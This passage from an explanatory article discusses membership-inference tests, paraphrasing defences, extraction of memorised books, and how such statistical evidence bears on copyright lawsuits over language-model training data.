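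Repetition made a much larger difference. The researchers inserted some scientific papers several times:

| Copies inserted | Average effect on loss per token | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, up to the maximum of 32. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough, because each threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring papers out of about 100. But they suggest that an outsider has a much better chance of detecting a work that many websites have copied.

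### From one document to a collection

Evidence also accumulates across documents. The average effect of one exposure, measured within pairs, was 0.71 standard deviations. A test that should detect training 80% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5%, therefore needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64 + 0.84}{0.71}\right)^2 \approx 12.2$$

pairs, which rounds up to 13. The numbers 1.64 and 0.84 are the standard Gaussian values for a 5% error rate and an 80% detection rate. With a comparison model trained from the public recipe, the test needs 14 pairs. With the published checkpoint from before the last stage of training, which anyone can download, it needs 87.

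A publisher with thousands of articles could therefore have a strong case where a writer with one article has none. But each article must be compared with a similar text that was not in the training data, and a larger collection does not correct for a bad match. The researchers compared groups of 13 scientific papers with StackExchange posts, having left both out of the training data. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, because training on other scientific papers had made these easier to predict too. Zhang and colleagues' objection to unmatched comparison texts therefore also applies to collections.

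Developers usually tune a model after pre-training, for example to follow instructions, and this makes an outsider's test harder. When Banaei and colleagues applied the official tuning recipe to both the target model and the comparison model, 89% of the average effect remained and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. An outsider would have to tune the comparison model in the same way.

The outsider's copy of a text may also differ from the developer's. In one part of the experiment, the model trained on the LaTeX source of papers. When the researchers measured the effect on text extracted from PDFs of the same papers, it was about a third as large, with a wide margin of error.

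OLMo 2 is an unusually favourable case for membership inference because its recipe and data are public, so a tester can train a close comparison model. But the tester can also search the data for the text directly. An outsider would need the test for a closed model, where most of this information is not public.

### When the developer rewrites the text first

A developer who expects a lawsuit might paraphrase the data before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe this as a contest between a prosecutor, who has the text and can query the model, and an accused developer, who may rewrite training texts as long as the meaning stays the same. A judge who can't see the training data decides between them. The researchers argue that a test gives reliable evidence only if its score stays nearly the same when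 the developer trains on a paraphrase.

They had commercial language models rewrite each passage three times, then kept the version that was closest in meaning and shared the fewest words with the original. A stricter version also removed names, numbers, dates and the document's structure. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA for three epochs on the original or rewritten texts, and ran the attacks using the original texts. The table averages the results over five kinds of text, including Wikipedia articles and scientific papers.

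| Training text | Plain loss, AUC | Plain loss, TPR at 1% FPR | Loss compared with another model, AUC | Loss compared with another model, TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 3.3% | 0.88 | 17.2% |
| Paraphrased | 0.57 | 1.7% | 0.71 | 5.8% |
| Paraphrased, facts and structure removed | 0.53 | 1.0% | 0.60 | 2.4% |

A classifier that used only word counts had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.53, so the attacks were not simply detecting different kinds of text. Paraphrasing hid the training data less well when the researchers tuned all of the model's weights, with AUCs still at 0.7 to 0.8.

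Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference cannot stand alone as evidence. The experiment supports this more when the attack is used to clear a developer than when it is used to accuse one. Paraphrasing lowers the scores of texts the developer used, so the attack misses more of them, but it gives no reason to expect more false accusations. A low score is also correct in a narrow sense, since the model never trained on the exact text, but the author would complain that the developer copied the work in order to rewrite it.

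It is less clear that the rewritten data was as useful to the developer. Three language models graded answers to questions about the texts. The average grade was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals, 52.8 after training on paraphrases and 49.1 after training on the stricter version. Training on the originals added only 1.7 points, so the grades are a weak measure of how much content each model retained. The prosecutor in the experiment also didn't adapt, for example by testing several paraphrases of the same text, which the researchers leave to future work.

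Paraphrasing would probably remove a random string hidden in ordinary prose. The milder version of paraphrasing copies code blocks and identifiers unchanged, so hashes could remain.

### Statistical evidence in court

In the United States, expert evidence has to be reliable, and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision lists a technique's known or potential error rate among the factors a judge may consider. Zhang and colleagues object that an outsider can't supply this error rate. A November 2026 article by the German research centre RC Trust reported the computer scientist Ivan Habernal's view that membership inference can provide evidence but not definitive proof that a model was trained on a particular book.

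The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the TPR to the FPR. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes a way to mark texts before publication. It reports a detection rate of 73.4% at an FPR of 1% for a seven-billion-parameter model at an injection rate of 10%, which is a ratio of 73. The paper cites 10 as a common threshold for strong evidence in forensic statistics. At a ratio of 73, a detection would raise a 1% prior chance that the developer used the texts to 43%. For a single exposure in OLMo 2, with one threshold for all sources, the ratio was 3.8, which would raise 1% to only 3.7%.

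Courts have so far had little need for membership inference. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court ruled that training on books was fair use. According to Ertan and colleagues, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, most of them about training. They note that defendants in the training cases concede copying the works into their training data but argue that the copying was fair use. Membership inference matters more when a developer denies using a work or refuses to say whether it did.

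A separate question is whether the model itself contains a copy. Cooper and Lemley, who has represented AI companies in some of these cases, expect courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract the work from it. They call this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current law. In 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its output, while the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. United States courts have not yet decided the question.

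If proof requires extracting the text from the model, a membership score would be weak evidence, because a model can give a detectable signal for a text that nobody could extract from it.

### What extraction can prove

Extraction is also the third kind of proof that Zhang and colleagues accept. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long passage, the chance that a model trained without that passage would do the same is roughly

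$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of prompts tried and $|\mathcal{U}|$ is the number of plausible continuations. Even if each of 50 tokens had only two equally plausible options, there would be about $10^{15}$ continuations, and a million prompts would give a false-positive rate of about one in a billion. The formula assumes that all continuations are equally likely, so it doesn't work for standard legal phrases, famous quotations or text that the prompt already contains. Nor does it show where the developer got the text, since a pirated copy and a licensed one would have the same effect.

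Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could reproduce almost the whole book nearly word for word. Discussion of the book on other websites is a poor explanation for this, though it might explain why a model knows the characters.

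Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that commercial models can also reproduce book text, though not every attempt succeeded. A failed attempt is weak evidence that the developer did not use a book, because models memorize most of their training texts too weakly for extraction. An author whose book is neither famous nor widely copied will therefore probably need a marker inserted before publication, or a court order to disclose the training data, to prove that the book was used.
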